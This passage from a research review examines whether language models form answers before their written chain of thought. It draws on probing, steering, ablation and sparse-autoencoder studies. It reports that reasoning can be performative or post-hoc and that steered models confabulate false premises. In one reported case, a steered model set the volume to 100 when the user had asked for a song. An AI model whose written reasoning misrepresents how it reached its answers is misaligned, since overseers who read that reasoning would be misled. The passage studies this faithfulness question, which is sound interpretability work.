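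Comparing models on Logical Deduction shows the opposite pattern, however. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy by 24 points, the largest gain of all, yet its answers were the easiest to predict in advance. Gemma 2 2B's answers were the hardest to predict. It got only 62% of the questions right with or without reasoning, so many of its answers may have depended on the random choices the software makes when it picks each token, which no probe could predict. A low AUC can therefore mean either that the model hasn't formed an answer yet or that its answers are erratic.

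Other tasks show even less sign of an early answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) used artificial puzzles in which the model had to follow a chain of rules to choose among several candidates. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of them with written reasoning, but a probe at the end of the prompt identified its final answer only 17.8% of the time, compared with 18.0% for guessing. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, a similar probe scored 26.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. Han and colleagues showed that their MMLU probe could detect an artificial signal planted in the activations, but the model might store its answer in a different form, so they don't conclude that the answer was absent. On the puzzles, they probed the end of the prompt only at the last layer, whereas Cox and colleagues searched every layer.

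### Steering along the probe's direction

To find out whether the models use what the probe reads, Cox and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations as the model wrote, a technique called steering. Let $w$ be the probe's direction, the "yes" average minus the "no" average, and let $t_0$ be the position of the colon. At the layer with the highest AUC, they replaced each later activation $x_t$ with

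$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha w, \qquad t > t_0$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The researchers steered only on questions that the model had originally answered correctly, always towards the wrong answer, and increased the size of $\alpha$ from 2 to 20 in steps of 2. These pushes are big, since an $\alpha$ of 1 would already move an activation by the whole distance between the two averages.

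A push that large might damage the model whatever its direction, so the researchers also steered with random directions perpendicular to $w$ and equally long, as a baseline. Suppose $w$ is (2, 1), so that (1, −2) is a perpendicular vector of the same length. An activation of (5, 3) has a dot product of 13 with $w$. Steering along $w$ with $\alpha = -2$ moves the activation to (1, 1) and reduces the product to 3. Steering along (1, −2) with the same $\alpha$ moves it just as far, to (3, 7), but the product is still 13 because none of the movement is along $w$.

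Steering along the probe's direction flipped more than half of the answers, and it flipped more than steering along random directions did for every model and task. The gap was widest for the two largest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, because random directions had less effect on them than on the smaller models. Their probe directions were no more effective than those of the smaller models.

As the pushes grew stronger, the flip rate for random directions generally levelled off around 50%. Cox and colleagues explain that a model too damaged to reason guesses, and a guess between two options is wrong half the time. So a 50% flip rate means little by itself, and the evidence is how much more often the probe's direction flips the answer than random directions do.

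That comparison is imperfect because only the random pushes included questions the model had originally got wrong. The flip rates also leave out replies with no recognisable answer, which were common under strong steering.

### What the models wrote while steered

When steering flipped an answer, the model still wrote reasoning before giving it. Cox and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge whether that reasoning contained a false premise and whether the answer followed from the reasoning.

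In some cases, called confabulation, the model invented a premise and drew the conclusion it supported. Qwen 2.5 1.5B originally answered no when asked whether "telling on people" was appropriate. When steered, it equated telling on people with whistleblowing, called this commendable, and answered yes. In other cases, called non-entailment, the premises were true but the answer didn't follow. Gemma 2 2B correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that they were the cheapest.

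Many other steered replies failed on both counts, with false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow even from those. To check the judge's consistency, the researchers had it classify a random sample of 200 steered replies a second time, and it gave 81.5% of them the same label as before. In the first round, it had labeled 108 of the 200 as failing on both counts, 47 as confabulations and 40 as non-entailment. It had labeled the other five as sound, which must be a mistake, since all the answers were wrong.

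These proportions matter for one objection to the steering result, that strong steering simply damages the model's reasoning. Cox and colleagues answer that confabulation requires intact reasoning, because the model has to choose a falsehood that supports the new answer. That is a good argument for the 47 confabulations, but the 108 responses that failed on both counts look much more like damage, and this group grew as steering got stronger. I think damage explains a good share of the flips, but not why the probe's direction works better than random ones.

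### Models trained to reason at length

Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, meaning one trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 on Anachronisms but was considerably lower than in the other models on the remaining tasks. Steering flipped few answers on any task, even Anachronisms, and did no better than the random baseline. The researchers suggest that reasoning models do more of their deciding in the written text because training rewarded text that leads to right answers.

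Another explanation is that the steering method doesn't suit this model. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, left the model out of their own steering experiments because they thought this design needed a different technique.

They steered two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. In their tests, a model receives a request and a list of tools, such as a function that sets the volume, and decides whether to call one. A linear probe predicted the choice before the first word of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both sets of questions. The strongest steering flipped between 11% and 79% of the choices, depending on the model, the question set and which way they steered. As a control, they steered with a direction that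 separates true from false statements in unrelated logic problems, and this flipped no choices. This control is more demanding than a random direction, which may not correspond to anything the model represents.

In one request, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music. When steered towards calling a tool, it reasoned that the user must want the volume function, then set the volume to 100. So reasoning models can also justify a choice that steering has pushed them into, and GPT-OSS 20B's resistance may not be typical.

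### Removing the reasoning, or replacing it

If a model has its answer before it writes, deleting the reasoning should rarely change that answer. Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, and the answer usually stayed the same. It flipped more than 20% of the time in only two pairings of model and task, both in Sports Understanding (52% for Gemma 2 9B and 32% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B).

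GPT-5 created the misleading version by making small edits to each model's reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the lowest and highest flip rates among the five models, each measured on 50 correctly answered questions.

| Task | Reasoning replaced by an ellipsis | Reasoning edited to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social Chemistry | 0–2% | 10–38% |
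| Sports Understanding | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical Deduction | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Misleading reasoning changed more answers on Anachronisms than on any other task, even though a probe could predict the answer there almost perfectly before the model wrote anything. An answer can therefore form early and still change in response to what the model reads in its own reasoning, and Cox and colleagues say the models hold such answers "defeasibly".

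The low figures for Logical Deduction are harder to explain. Reasoning raised Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy there from 72% to 83%, so at least 13% of its correct answers should have been wrong without it, yet none of the 50 flipped. This may be because, as the researchers point out, the prompt in the ellipsis test still contained worked examples with full reasoning, whereas the prompt for direct answers showed only the examples' answers. The model may have learned enough from those examples to do the deduction without writing it out once the ellipsis forced it to answer. If so, the ellipsis test can't show that it had the answer at the colon.

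How strongly a model follows bad reasoning also depends on whether it has a chance to recover. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in Gemma 2 9B's reasoning, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The model ended with a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on a collection of harder reasoning tasks. In this experiment, the written step mattered more on tasks the model found difficult. Cox and colleagues found the most flips on a task that Gemma 2 9B could do well without reasoning, but they rewrote the whole chain, which left no sound steps to return to. Jia and Mu's model could ignore the altered step or correct it as it continued.

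### The case for and against a "pre-committed answer"

Cox and colleagues call what the probe finds the "pre-committed answer". They argue that a representation of this answer must both predict and influence the final answer, and that their direction does both. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the interpretation.

The probe might instead be detecting something about the question. The model has processed the whole prompt by the time it reaches the colon, so the activation there can reflect anything in the prompt. For an anachronism question, this might be a general signal that two things don't belong together. That signal would predict the answer very well even if the model had not yet chosen one.

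The results rule out the simplest version of this objection, that the probe detects the correct answer from the question. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 67% of the Anachronisms questions right with written reasoning, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. Unless most of the failures were replies the researchers couldn't interpret, the probe must have predicted the model's mistakes as well. But the same features of a question that cause the model's mistakes could also determine the probe's predictions.

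Cox and colleagues accept much of this. When they passed the probe directions through the model's output layer to see which words they corresponded to, the results included many meaningless fragments, but also "impossible" for Anachronisms and "unacceptable" and "inappropriate" for Social Chemistry. They conclude that the probes recover general concepts rather than a record of whether the answer is A or B. They think it is reasonable to call such a concept the pre-committed answer when its presence is enough to determine the answer. The difference may be slight when the question is whether a sentence contains an anachronism. Asking about the same sentences in two ways, "Is this plausible?" and "Is this implausible?", could test which of the two a probe detects. Its reading should reverse between the two questions if it detects the answer, but not if it detects the concept.

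The steering experiment has a more serious gap. It edits only positions after the colon, so the activation in which the probe found the early answer stays unchanged, and attention heads can still read it. The experiment shows that pushing later activations along this direction changes the answer, which could happen in at least three ways. The push might override an earlier decision, change the reasoning the model writes, or act directly on the activation from which the model produces "yes" or "no".

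Cox and colleagues use the cases of non-entailment to argue that steering does more than change the written reasoning. If Gemma 2 2B writes that limes are the cheapest and then denies it, the text can't have produced the answer. This is convincing for those cases, but steering is still active when the model writes its final answer. A push towards "implausible" at that point would produce the same contradiction even if the model had made no decision at the colon. The confabulations are also what we'd see if steering changed the reasoning and the model then followed it.

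Esakkiraja and colleagues' results suggest that steering acts partly through the reasoning. They tested Qwen3-4B with its reasoning switched on and off. On one set of questions, the strongest push towards calling a tool flipped 62% of choices with reasoning and 29% without. If steering only altered a decision made beforehand, reasoning shouldn't make the model so much easier to flip. A long chain of thought gives the push many more positions to act on, and each altered sentence can influence the next. A cleaner test of pre-commitment would edit only the activation at the colon.

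Han and colleagues also tried steering, but in a preliminary check it didn't change the answer in any of 400 cases, even when they steered just as the model was about to answer. They therefore don't treat their result as evidence against Cox and colleagues. Similarly, Jia and Mu could use probes to predict whether Gemma 2 9B would ignore, correct or follow an altered step, but steering along a single probe direction didn't change which of these it did, so a direction that predicts behaviour well may give little control over it.

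*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* offers a better candidate for an early answer. In models from three families, it identifies a direction that records whether the model treats an answer option as correct. This direction appears at the last few tokens of each option and the separator after it, so the model has assessed the options before it starts to reason. Steering along the direction made the models confabulate reasoning for the chosen option. Post-hoc reasoning was less common on questions that needed step-by-step mathematics, which is consistent with the probes' weaker performance on Logical Deduction.

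"Commitment" also suggests that the answer has stopped changing, which one reading at the colon can't establish. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) treats commitment as a question of when the model's preference among the possible answers becomes stable, which requires tracking that preference as the text grows. In Esakkiraja and colleagues' experiments, the choice that the probe read before the reasoning matched the one it read at the end more than 80% of the time. The early leaning was therefore strong, but some choices changed along the way.

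*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a small study of one question, suggests how such a leaning might be overcome. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 replies. Nine of the ten replies that recommended driving came after the model reasoned at length. Jo also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation, the oracle read "walk" in 15 of 22 replies, compared with 17% of readings on unrelated text. It did so even in five of the six replies that went on to recommend driving.

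Jo takes this to mean that the model defaults to walking and that long reasoning occasionally overrides the default. But the oracle still returned "walk" after that reasoning, immediately before the model recommended driving. The oracle may have been detecting the influence of the short distance in the question rather than a decision.

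## What is a probe reading when it finds the answer partway through?

Cox and colleagues probed the model at the colon before the reasoning began. Other researchers probe throughout the chain of thought to find when the model settles on its answer. If a probe can decode the answer long before the model stops writing, much of the text may contribute nothing to that answer. But a model often names several possible answers as it reasons, and its activations have to encode each one just before it is written. A researcher could easily mistake this encoding of an upcoming word for a settled answer.

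### Early readings on easy questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), on four-option questions. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a re-checked version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The researchers tried three ways to predict a model's final choice from its reasoning so far. They trained a probe on the activations, cut the reasoning off and forced the model to answer, and asked a second model, the monitor, to read the text and either name the option the first model had settled on or reply "N/A".

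A linear probe on a single activation mostly failed. On DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux answers it averaged 31.9% across all positions, where chance was about 28%. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which reads every activation at one layer up to the current position $t$. In its simplest form it gives each position a weight and classifies the weighted average:

$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot x_j)}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q \cdot x_i)}, \qquad p(k) \propto \exp\Big(w_k \cdot \sum_{j \le t} a_j x_j\Big)$$

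The probe learns $q$, which determines how much each position counts, and $w_k$, which scores option $k$. It averaged 88.0%. The same probe trained on random labels scored 28.2%, but that control is weak because a probe can't learn anything about real answers from random labels.

When an attention probe finds the answer 500 tokens into the reasoning, the information may come from an activation hundreds of tokens earlier, or from the question. In DeepSeek-R1, attention probes predicted the answer better than chance while the model was still processing the question. These probes can show that the answer is available somewhere in the text so far, but not that the model represents it at the current position.

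On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were far more accurate than the monitor from the start. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option a probability above 90% from the first step, yet DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, and they measured it by comparing how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose as the text grew. For DeepSeek-R1, the two rates differed by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227.

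These gaps depend partly on the monitor, which was instructed to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early. They would probably have been smaller if the monitor had been instructed to guess sooner. Forced answering doesn't have this weakness, and it also recovered many MMLU-Redux answers early.

The researchers also used the probe to decide when to stop the model. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens and again kept 97%. (The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% and 30%, without thresholds.) So the remaining text seldom changed the outcome. In one exception, a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in one option before the model accounted for the question specifying Python 3 and switched to another. The probe's confidence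 estimates how likely the model is to end on a given answer, so if it is well calibrated, one in ten of its 90% readings should be wrong.

### Answers that appear only at the end

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, studied twelve tasks using Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on those tasks. Their probe, Tele-Lens, passes one activation at a time through a small trained network and then through the model's own output layer to predict the final answer.

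In a task called Parity, the model had to say whether a given digit occurred an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Its chain of thought went through the digits in order. For the specially trained model, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 just after each of the three digits before the last, then 0.97 just after the last. For Qwen3-32B, the probability rose similarly, from 0.51 to 0.94. In another task, the model had to decide whether two points in a network were connected, and the probe could read the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

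On MMLU and a set of common-sense questions, the probe's accuracy rose much earlier. Xu and colleagues think these early readings reflect a rough impression of the answer, because they were right less often than the same model answering without reasoning. This comparison is suggestive, but an imperfect probe would also score below the model it reads. The early signal still helped decide when to skip the reasoning. With a strict confidence threshold applied to the first five tokens, Qwen3-32B skipped it on 16.2% of the common-sense questions, 12.4% of the MMLU questions and none of the Parity problems. Its overall accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

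The two studies therefore agree more than they first appear to, since both find early answers on questions that mainly need recall and later ones on questions that need several steps. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can act or abstain, also found a late rise in probe performance. Over the first three-quarters of the reasoning, a probe predicted the model's decision with an AUC between 0.64 and 0.68, about as well as a classifier that used only text (0.63), but by the end the probe's AUC reached 0.976. The paper warns that a probe at that point may be reading information copied from the explanation the model has just written.

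### A sharp boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located the decision by asking what the model would answer if it had to stop. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, added a phrase that elicited an answer, and recorded the probability $p_i$ of the answer's first token. The commitment boundary $i^*$ is the sentence that raises this probability most:

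$$\Delta_i = p_i - p_{i-1}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i \Delta_i$$

Suppose the probability is 0.10 with no reasoning, and 0.15, 0.20, 0.85 and 0.90 after the first, second, third and fourth sentences. The largest jump, 0.65, comes at the third sentence, so that sentence is the boundary.

Every chain has a largest jump, so this definition always produces a boundary. The evidence that the boundary is sharp is the size of that jump, which was typically 4.6 times the second largest for GPT-OSS 20B on a set of competition-style mathematics problems. The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Across four tasks, it came after 13–23% of the tokens on average for Gemma 4 26B and after 43–68% for GPT-OSS 20B. The analysis included only chains where the model answered wrongly without reasoning and where reasoning greatly raised its confidence, so the text before the boundary helped the model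 reach its answer.

To test the text after the boundary, Scalena and colleagues changed numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on harder competition problems. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed 20% of its numbers, the model gave its original answer in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole chain and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it gave that answer in 95%. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. They conclude that the later text has little or no influence on the answer. The comparison is biased toward that conclusion, because the second condition left an intact solution for the model to read. Even so, changing half the later numbers altered the answer in 28% of runs.

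The boundary may also be the sentence where the model first writes its answer, since a model forced to answer after that point can copy it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that a model given a completed chain tends to read the stated answer instead of retracing the steps. In the same study, accuracy was 1.5% when generation was stopped before any steps, 27% after the third step and 56% after the complete chain. If the boundary is the first written answer, stopping there could still save tokens, but it wouldn't reveal a decision the model made before writing it down.

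Scalena and colleagues also trained attention probes to tell from the activations whether the model had no firm answer, a temporary one or its final one. On GPT-OSS 20B, the probe detected the boundary on time or shortly afterwards in 92% of chains, and at exactly the right sentence in 27%. Because its training labels came from forced answering, the probe could have succeeded by detecting that the answer had just appeared in the text.

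The researchers disagree about what a model's expressions of doubt mean. Boppana and colleagues think they are mostly genuine. In chains where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above, DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation 0.020 times per step, compared with 0.045 in other chains. But easier questions may give a model less reason to reconsider, which could also explain the difference. Scalena and colleagues found that words such as "wait" and "but" opened sentences about as often after the forced answer had stopped changing as before.

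### Two targets at one position

Han and colleagues tested whether a probe might be reading the upcoming word. Qwen3.5-4B solved their rule-chain puzzles in writing, and a probe could read the final answer only close to where the model wrote it. The probe's accuracy was 18.2%, about chance, sixteen tokens before the model first named the answer in its conclusion. Accuracy rose to 39.3% four tokens before the name and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. This looks more like preparation to write a word than a lasting record of a decision.

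They then looked at places where the upcoming word and the final answer differed. Suppose the candidates are Ana, Ben, Carl, Dina and Eve, the answer is Dina, and the model is about to write "Ben" for the first time. If it hasn't yet named Dina, they include the activation just before "Ben" in the test. They used only chains that ended in the correct answer, and took one position from each.

On these activations they trained two probes of the same design. One predicted the next mention, $M$ (Ben), and the other the final answer, $F$ (Dina). Each probe compared the activation $x$ with a vector $a_k$ for every candidate, using the score

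$$s_k = (Ux) \cdot (Va_k)$$

where $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices that reduce each vector to four numbers. The probe chose the candidate with the highest score.

The two targets need separate chance levels. With five candidates, guessing finds the final answer one time in five. But the next mention is never the correct answer at these positions, so a probe that had learned only to exclude the correct answer would guess among four and be right one time in four. For $K$ candidates the chance levels are $1/K$ and $1/(K-1)$, averaged over the puzzles. The emission gap is the difference between the two probes' gains over chance:

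$$\Delta_{\text{emit}} = \left[\mathrm{Acc}(M) - \mathbb{E}\!\left[\tfrac{1}{K-1}\right]\right] - \left[\mathrm{Acc}(F) - \mathbb{E}\!\left[\tfrac{1}{K}\right]\right]$$

For Qwen3.5-4B, the accuracies were 0.966 for the next mention and 0.221 for the final answer, with chance levels of 0.234 and 0.186. This gives

$$(0.966 - 0.234) - (0.221 - 0.186) = 0.732 - 0.035 = 0.697$$

or about 0.70. The final answer's gain of 0.035 could easily be chance. With 353 chains its standard error is about 0.021, so the gain is 1.7 standard errors, and the researchers had set the bar at three.

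The same pattern appeared in a second model and on a second task. The figures are medians of three training runs, so the gaps don't always exactly equal the differences between the figures.

| Model and task | Chains | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, rule puzzles | 353 | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rule puzzles | 308 | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |
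| Qwen3.5-4B, Logical Deduction | 379 | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) | 0.511 |

The Logical Deduction result is weaker. Only 61 chains there named a wrong candidate before the right one, so the researchers instead used a broader set that includes positions after the right answer had appeared.

The high score for the next mention is expected, because the model is about to write that word. The more informative result is that the final answer stayed near chance at the same positions. In Qwen3.5-4B on the rule puzzles, the researchers could read the next mention from layer 20 of 32 onwards and the final answer at none of the layers they tested, so the pattern there is not limited to the last layer, where the next word has to be available.

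### Would the probe have noticed the final answer?

A low score could mean that the probe was too insensitive, so Han and colleagues tested its sensitivity by adding the correct candidate's vector to the activations and training the probe again. For Qwen3.5-4B on the rule puzzles, the probe then found the final answer 97.5% of the time with the vector at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength and 24.9% at a thirtieth. Without the added vector, it scored 22.1%, lower than at any of these strengths. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score without the added vector was 24.0%, between its scores at a thirtieth and a tenth.

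So if these models were storing the final answer in the form the researchers planted, the signal was very faint. This check can't rule out that they were storing it in some other form. On Logical Deduction, the probe also missed the planted signal at a tenth of full strength, scoring 17.7% where chance was 17.3%, so its failure to find a natural signal there is weaker evidence that none was present.

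### A case where the final answer is easier to read

The same researchers found the opposite pattern in Qwen3-8B. They had the model answer MMLU questions in its thinking mode and, like Boppana and colleagues, used an attention probe over all the preceding text. They tested every position in the reasoning where the next option letter appeared within 64 tokens and differed from the model's final answer. They had fixed the rules before generating the data, though two earlier attempts with other models had failed their validity checks.

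The researchers compared each probe with a baseline that always predicted the most common letter. At layer 22, across 467 questions, the probe for the next letter beat its baseline by 23.0 percentage points and the probe for the final letter beat its baseline by 62.8, a difference of 39.8 points. At layer 31 the difference was 40.3 points, again in favor of the final-letter probe.

Later analyses of the same data suggest that this probe was reading the model's own choice or something closely tied to it. The probe beat its baseline by 40.2 points even at positions where the model hadn't yet referred to any option letter. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5%. Repeating the last letter mentioned would have beaten the baseline by only 17.5 points. The written answer did help the probe, whose accuracy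 rose from 73.1% to 90.0% after the final letter first appeared, on questions with test positions both before and after that point.

This reversal can't be attributed to any one cause, because the two settings differ in model, task, probe, choice of positions and use of thinking mode. The final letter is also the same at every position in a chain, so an attention probe can gather evidence for it from anywhere in the preceding text, whereas the next letter keeps changing. A predictor that used hindsight to choose the best single letter for each question would get every final letter right, but only 57.7% of the next letters.

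Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors by running both Qwen models on both tasks with the same procedure. They reported no comparison on the rule puzzles because the probes for the next mention didn't train reliably. In one check on Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of 12 improved even on their training data. In an exploratory result on MMLU, the final answer was again easier to read at layer 19 of that model, by 35.6 points. Since the same model showed the opposite pattern on the puzzles, a difference between models probably isn't the whole explanation.

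They also tried to reproduce the early readings of the answer in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, their probe predicted the final answer letter 29.4% of the time, close to the 26.7% baseline. But the probe used only the last 64 tokens, so it couldn't detect an answer stored near the question. Boppana and colleagues had also found that early answers were harder to read in smaller models.

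### Interventions that leave the question open

Han and colleagues' steering check changed none of 400 answers, so it can't show which signal the model uses. The steering did affect the model, changing the next token in 20 of 400 cases when they applied it before other mentions.

In an exploratory experiment, the researchers replaced the whole layer-20 activation before one candidate's name with the activation before another candidate's name in the same chain. The model then wrote the other name in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. Its final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without intervention. The change in the word is almost expected, because the complete activation contains what the model needs to write it, and the model could have recovered its answer from the rest of the text. The results therefore don't establish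 that the upcoming word and the answer are separate. The researchers also hadn't decided in advance how small an effect would count as none, so they don't claim that the answer is independent of the replaced activation.

Probes can also read intermediate results that are hard to control. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained probes on Olmo-3-7B to read carries, such as the 1 that moves to the next column when adding 7 and 8. The probes worked at the end of the prompt and two-thirds of the way through the reasoning, but steering along their directions didn't change the carries correctly. Dalton then copied activations between 64 pairs of problems with opposite carries, and the model never produced the complete answer that the new carry implied. A method that learned which part of the activation to swap succeeded in at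 most 12.5% of cases. Dalton may have edited the wrong places or assumed the wrong form for the carry, so these failures don't show that the model doesn't use it.

### Which claims about the moment of decision survive

There is good evidence that some models' final choices can be recovered early in their reasoning on easy multiple-choice questions. An answer letter that the model is about to write can't explain most of the probe readings from Qwen3-8B. Forced answering, which doesn't rely on a probe, supports the same conclusion in the larger models that Boppana and colleagues tested.

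Xu and colleagues' late readings are also evidence that the Parity answer wasn't decodable earlier, at least by their probe. The final jump to 0.97 is more ambiguous because the model has counted the last digit and is about to write the answer. The probe may be reading the completed calculation, the upcoming word or both.

Scalena and colleagues' boundary is valid as a claim about what the model would answer if someone stopped it. They acknowledge that the phrase they add pushes the model to commit to an answer when it might have kept reasoning. A stable forced answer can justify ending the reasoning early, but it doesn't show that the model had finished deciding.

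None of these studies has established the exact moment of a decision. To do so, researchers would need to read the final answer at a position where the upcoming word can't explain the reading. They would also need to change the answer's representation there with a separately validated method and see the model's final answer change.

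## How do sparse autoencoders find features of reasoning, and are they what they seem?

Before training a probe, Han and colleagues had to choose whether it should detect the next name the model would write or the final answer. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without choosing a label, because it learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, from a model's activations alone. They then have to work out what each feature means.

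Several groups have used SAEs to look for features of reasoning. Features that are more active in a chain of thought than in ordinary text are easy to find, but they may not represent reasoning. A chain of thought contains more phrases such as "wait" and "let's see", so a feature that responds only to those phrases would also be more active there.

### Breaking an activation into features

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list $f$ of feature strengths, which is usually many times longer than $x$. The decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the activation:

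$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets negative scores to zero, the two $b$ terms are learned offsets, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. With so many features available, the network could reproduce every activation by using a little of all of them, which would explain nothing. Training therefore has to discourage it from using many at once. The original method adds a penalty on the total strength of the features:

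$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. As Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, this penalty makes the SAE give too little strength to the features it uses. Suppose a feature should have strength 5. If the SAE gives it strength $z$, the loss is $(5-z)^2 + \beta z$, which is lowest at $z = 5 - \beta/2$, so with $\beta = 1$ the SAE gives it strength 4.5. A feature that should have a strength below $\beta/2$ gets a strength of zero.

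A top-k SAE avoids this by keeping the $k$ highest scores and setting the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, so training only has to reduce the reconstruction error.

For example, suppose a top-k SAE with four features and $k = 2$ receives the activation (3.1, 3.9, 2). To keep the arithmetic short, the offsets are zero and the encoder scores each feature by the dot product of its direction with the activation.

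| Feature | Direction | Score | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 4.98 | 4.98 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0.74 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.14 | 0 |

The decoder adds 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) to 2 × (0, 0, 1) and gets (2.988, 3.984, 2). The squared error is about 0.02, compared with a squared length of 28.8 for the activation, so the two features account for nearly all of it. Deleting both features still leaves the part they miss in the activation, where later layers of the model can use it.

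Researchers usually report reconstruction error as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the total squared error divided by the total squared distance of the activations from their average. A few enormous activations can make this fraction low even when the SAE reconstructs most activations poorly. Suppose 99 activations each lie at a squared distance of 1 from the average and one lies at 901. An SAE that reconstructs the large one perfectly but misses half the variance of the others leaves only about 5% unexplained overall.

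Language models produce such outliers, often at the first token of a text, and SAE developers tend to leave them out of training. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the main SAE collections for Gemma and Llama models exclude the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. The developers of Qwen-Scope, a newer collection, filter out very large activations but don't give the exact threshold. Error figures from different collections are therefore hard to compare.

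### Descriptions, and where the dictionaries come from

The SAE doesn't label feature 1 in the example, so researchers collect the passages where the feature is strongest and look for a pattern. If it were always strongest in sums, just before a "7", then "about to write 7" would be a reasonable first guess. Doing this by hand for tens of thousands of features takes too long, so a language model usually reads the passages and writes a short description of each feature.

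Automatic descriptions of features can be badly wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that separated Italian places from others almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Another approach starts from a behaviour and looks for the features that accompany it. In one example from *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The developers ranked the features by how strongly they activated on that reply, found one associated with Chinese text, and suppressed it. The model then answered in English.

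Many researchers use dictionaries that others have already trained. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a new collection and compares it with four others:

| Collection | Models | Parts of each model covered | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention outputs, MLPs | SlimPajama (public) |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 family | Residual stream, attention outputs, MLPs | Proprietary |
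| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 family | Residual stream, attention outputs, MLPs | Proprietary |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families | Residual stream | Proprietary |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Instruction-tuned Qwen3 models | Residual stream, attention outputs, MLPs | FineWeb-Edu (public) |

Qwen-Scope has a separate SAE for every layer of seven models. Each SAE has between about 32,000 and 128,000 features, of which 50 or 100 can be active on any one token. Six of the seven models are base models, without instruction tuning, which is a drawback for studying chains of thought because features learned from a base model may fit its later versions poorly. Most of the groups below that studied reasoning features avoided this problem by using SAEs trained on instruction-tuned or reasoning models.

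### Comparison with plain probes

If an SAE's features match the concepts a model uses, a probe built on those features should have an advantage, particularly when there are few labelled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page or a named athlete plays basketball.

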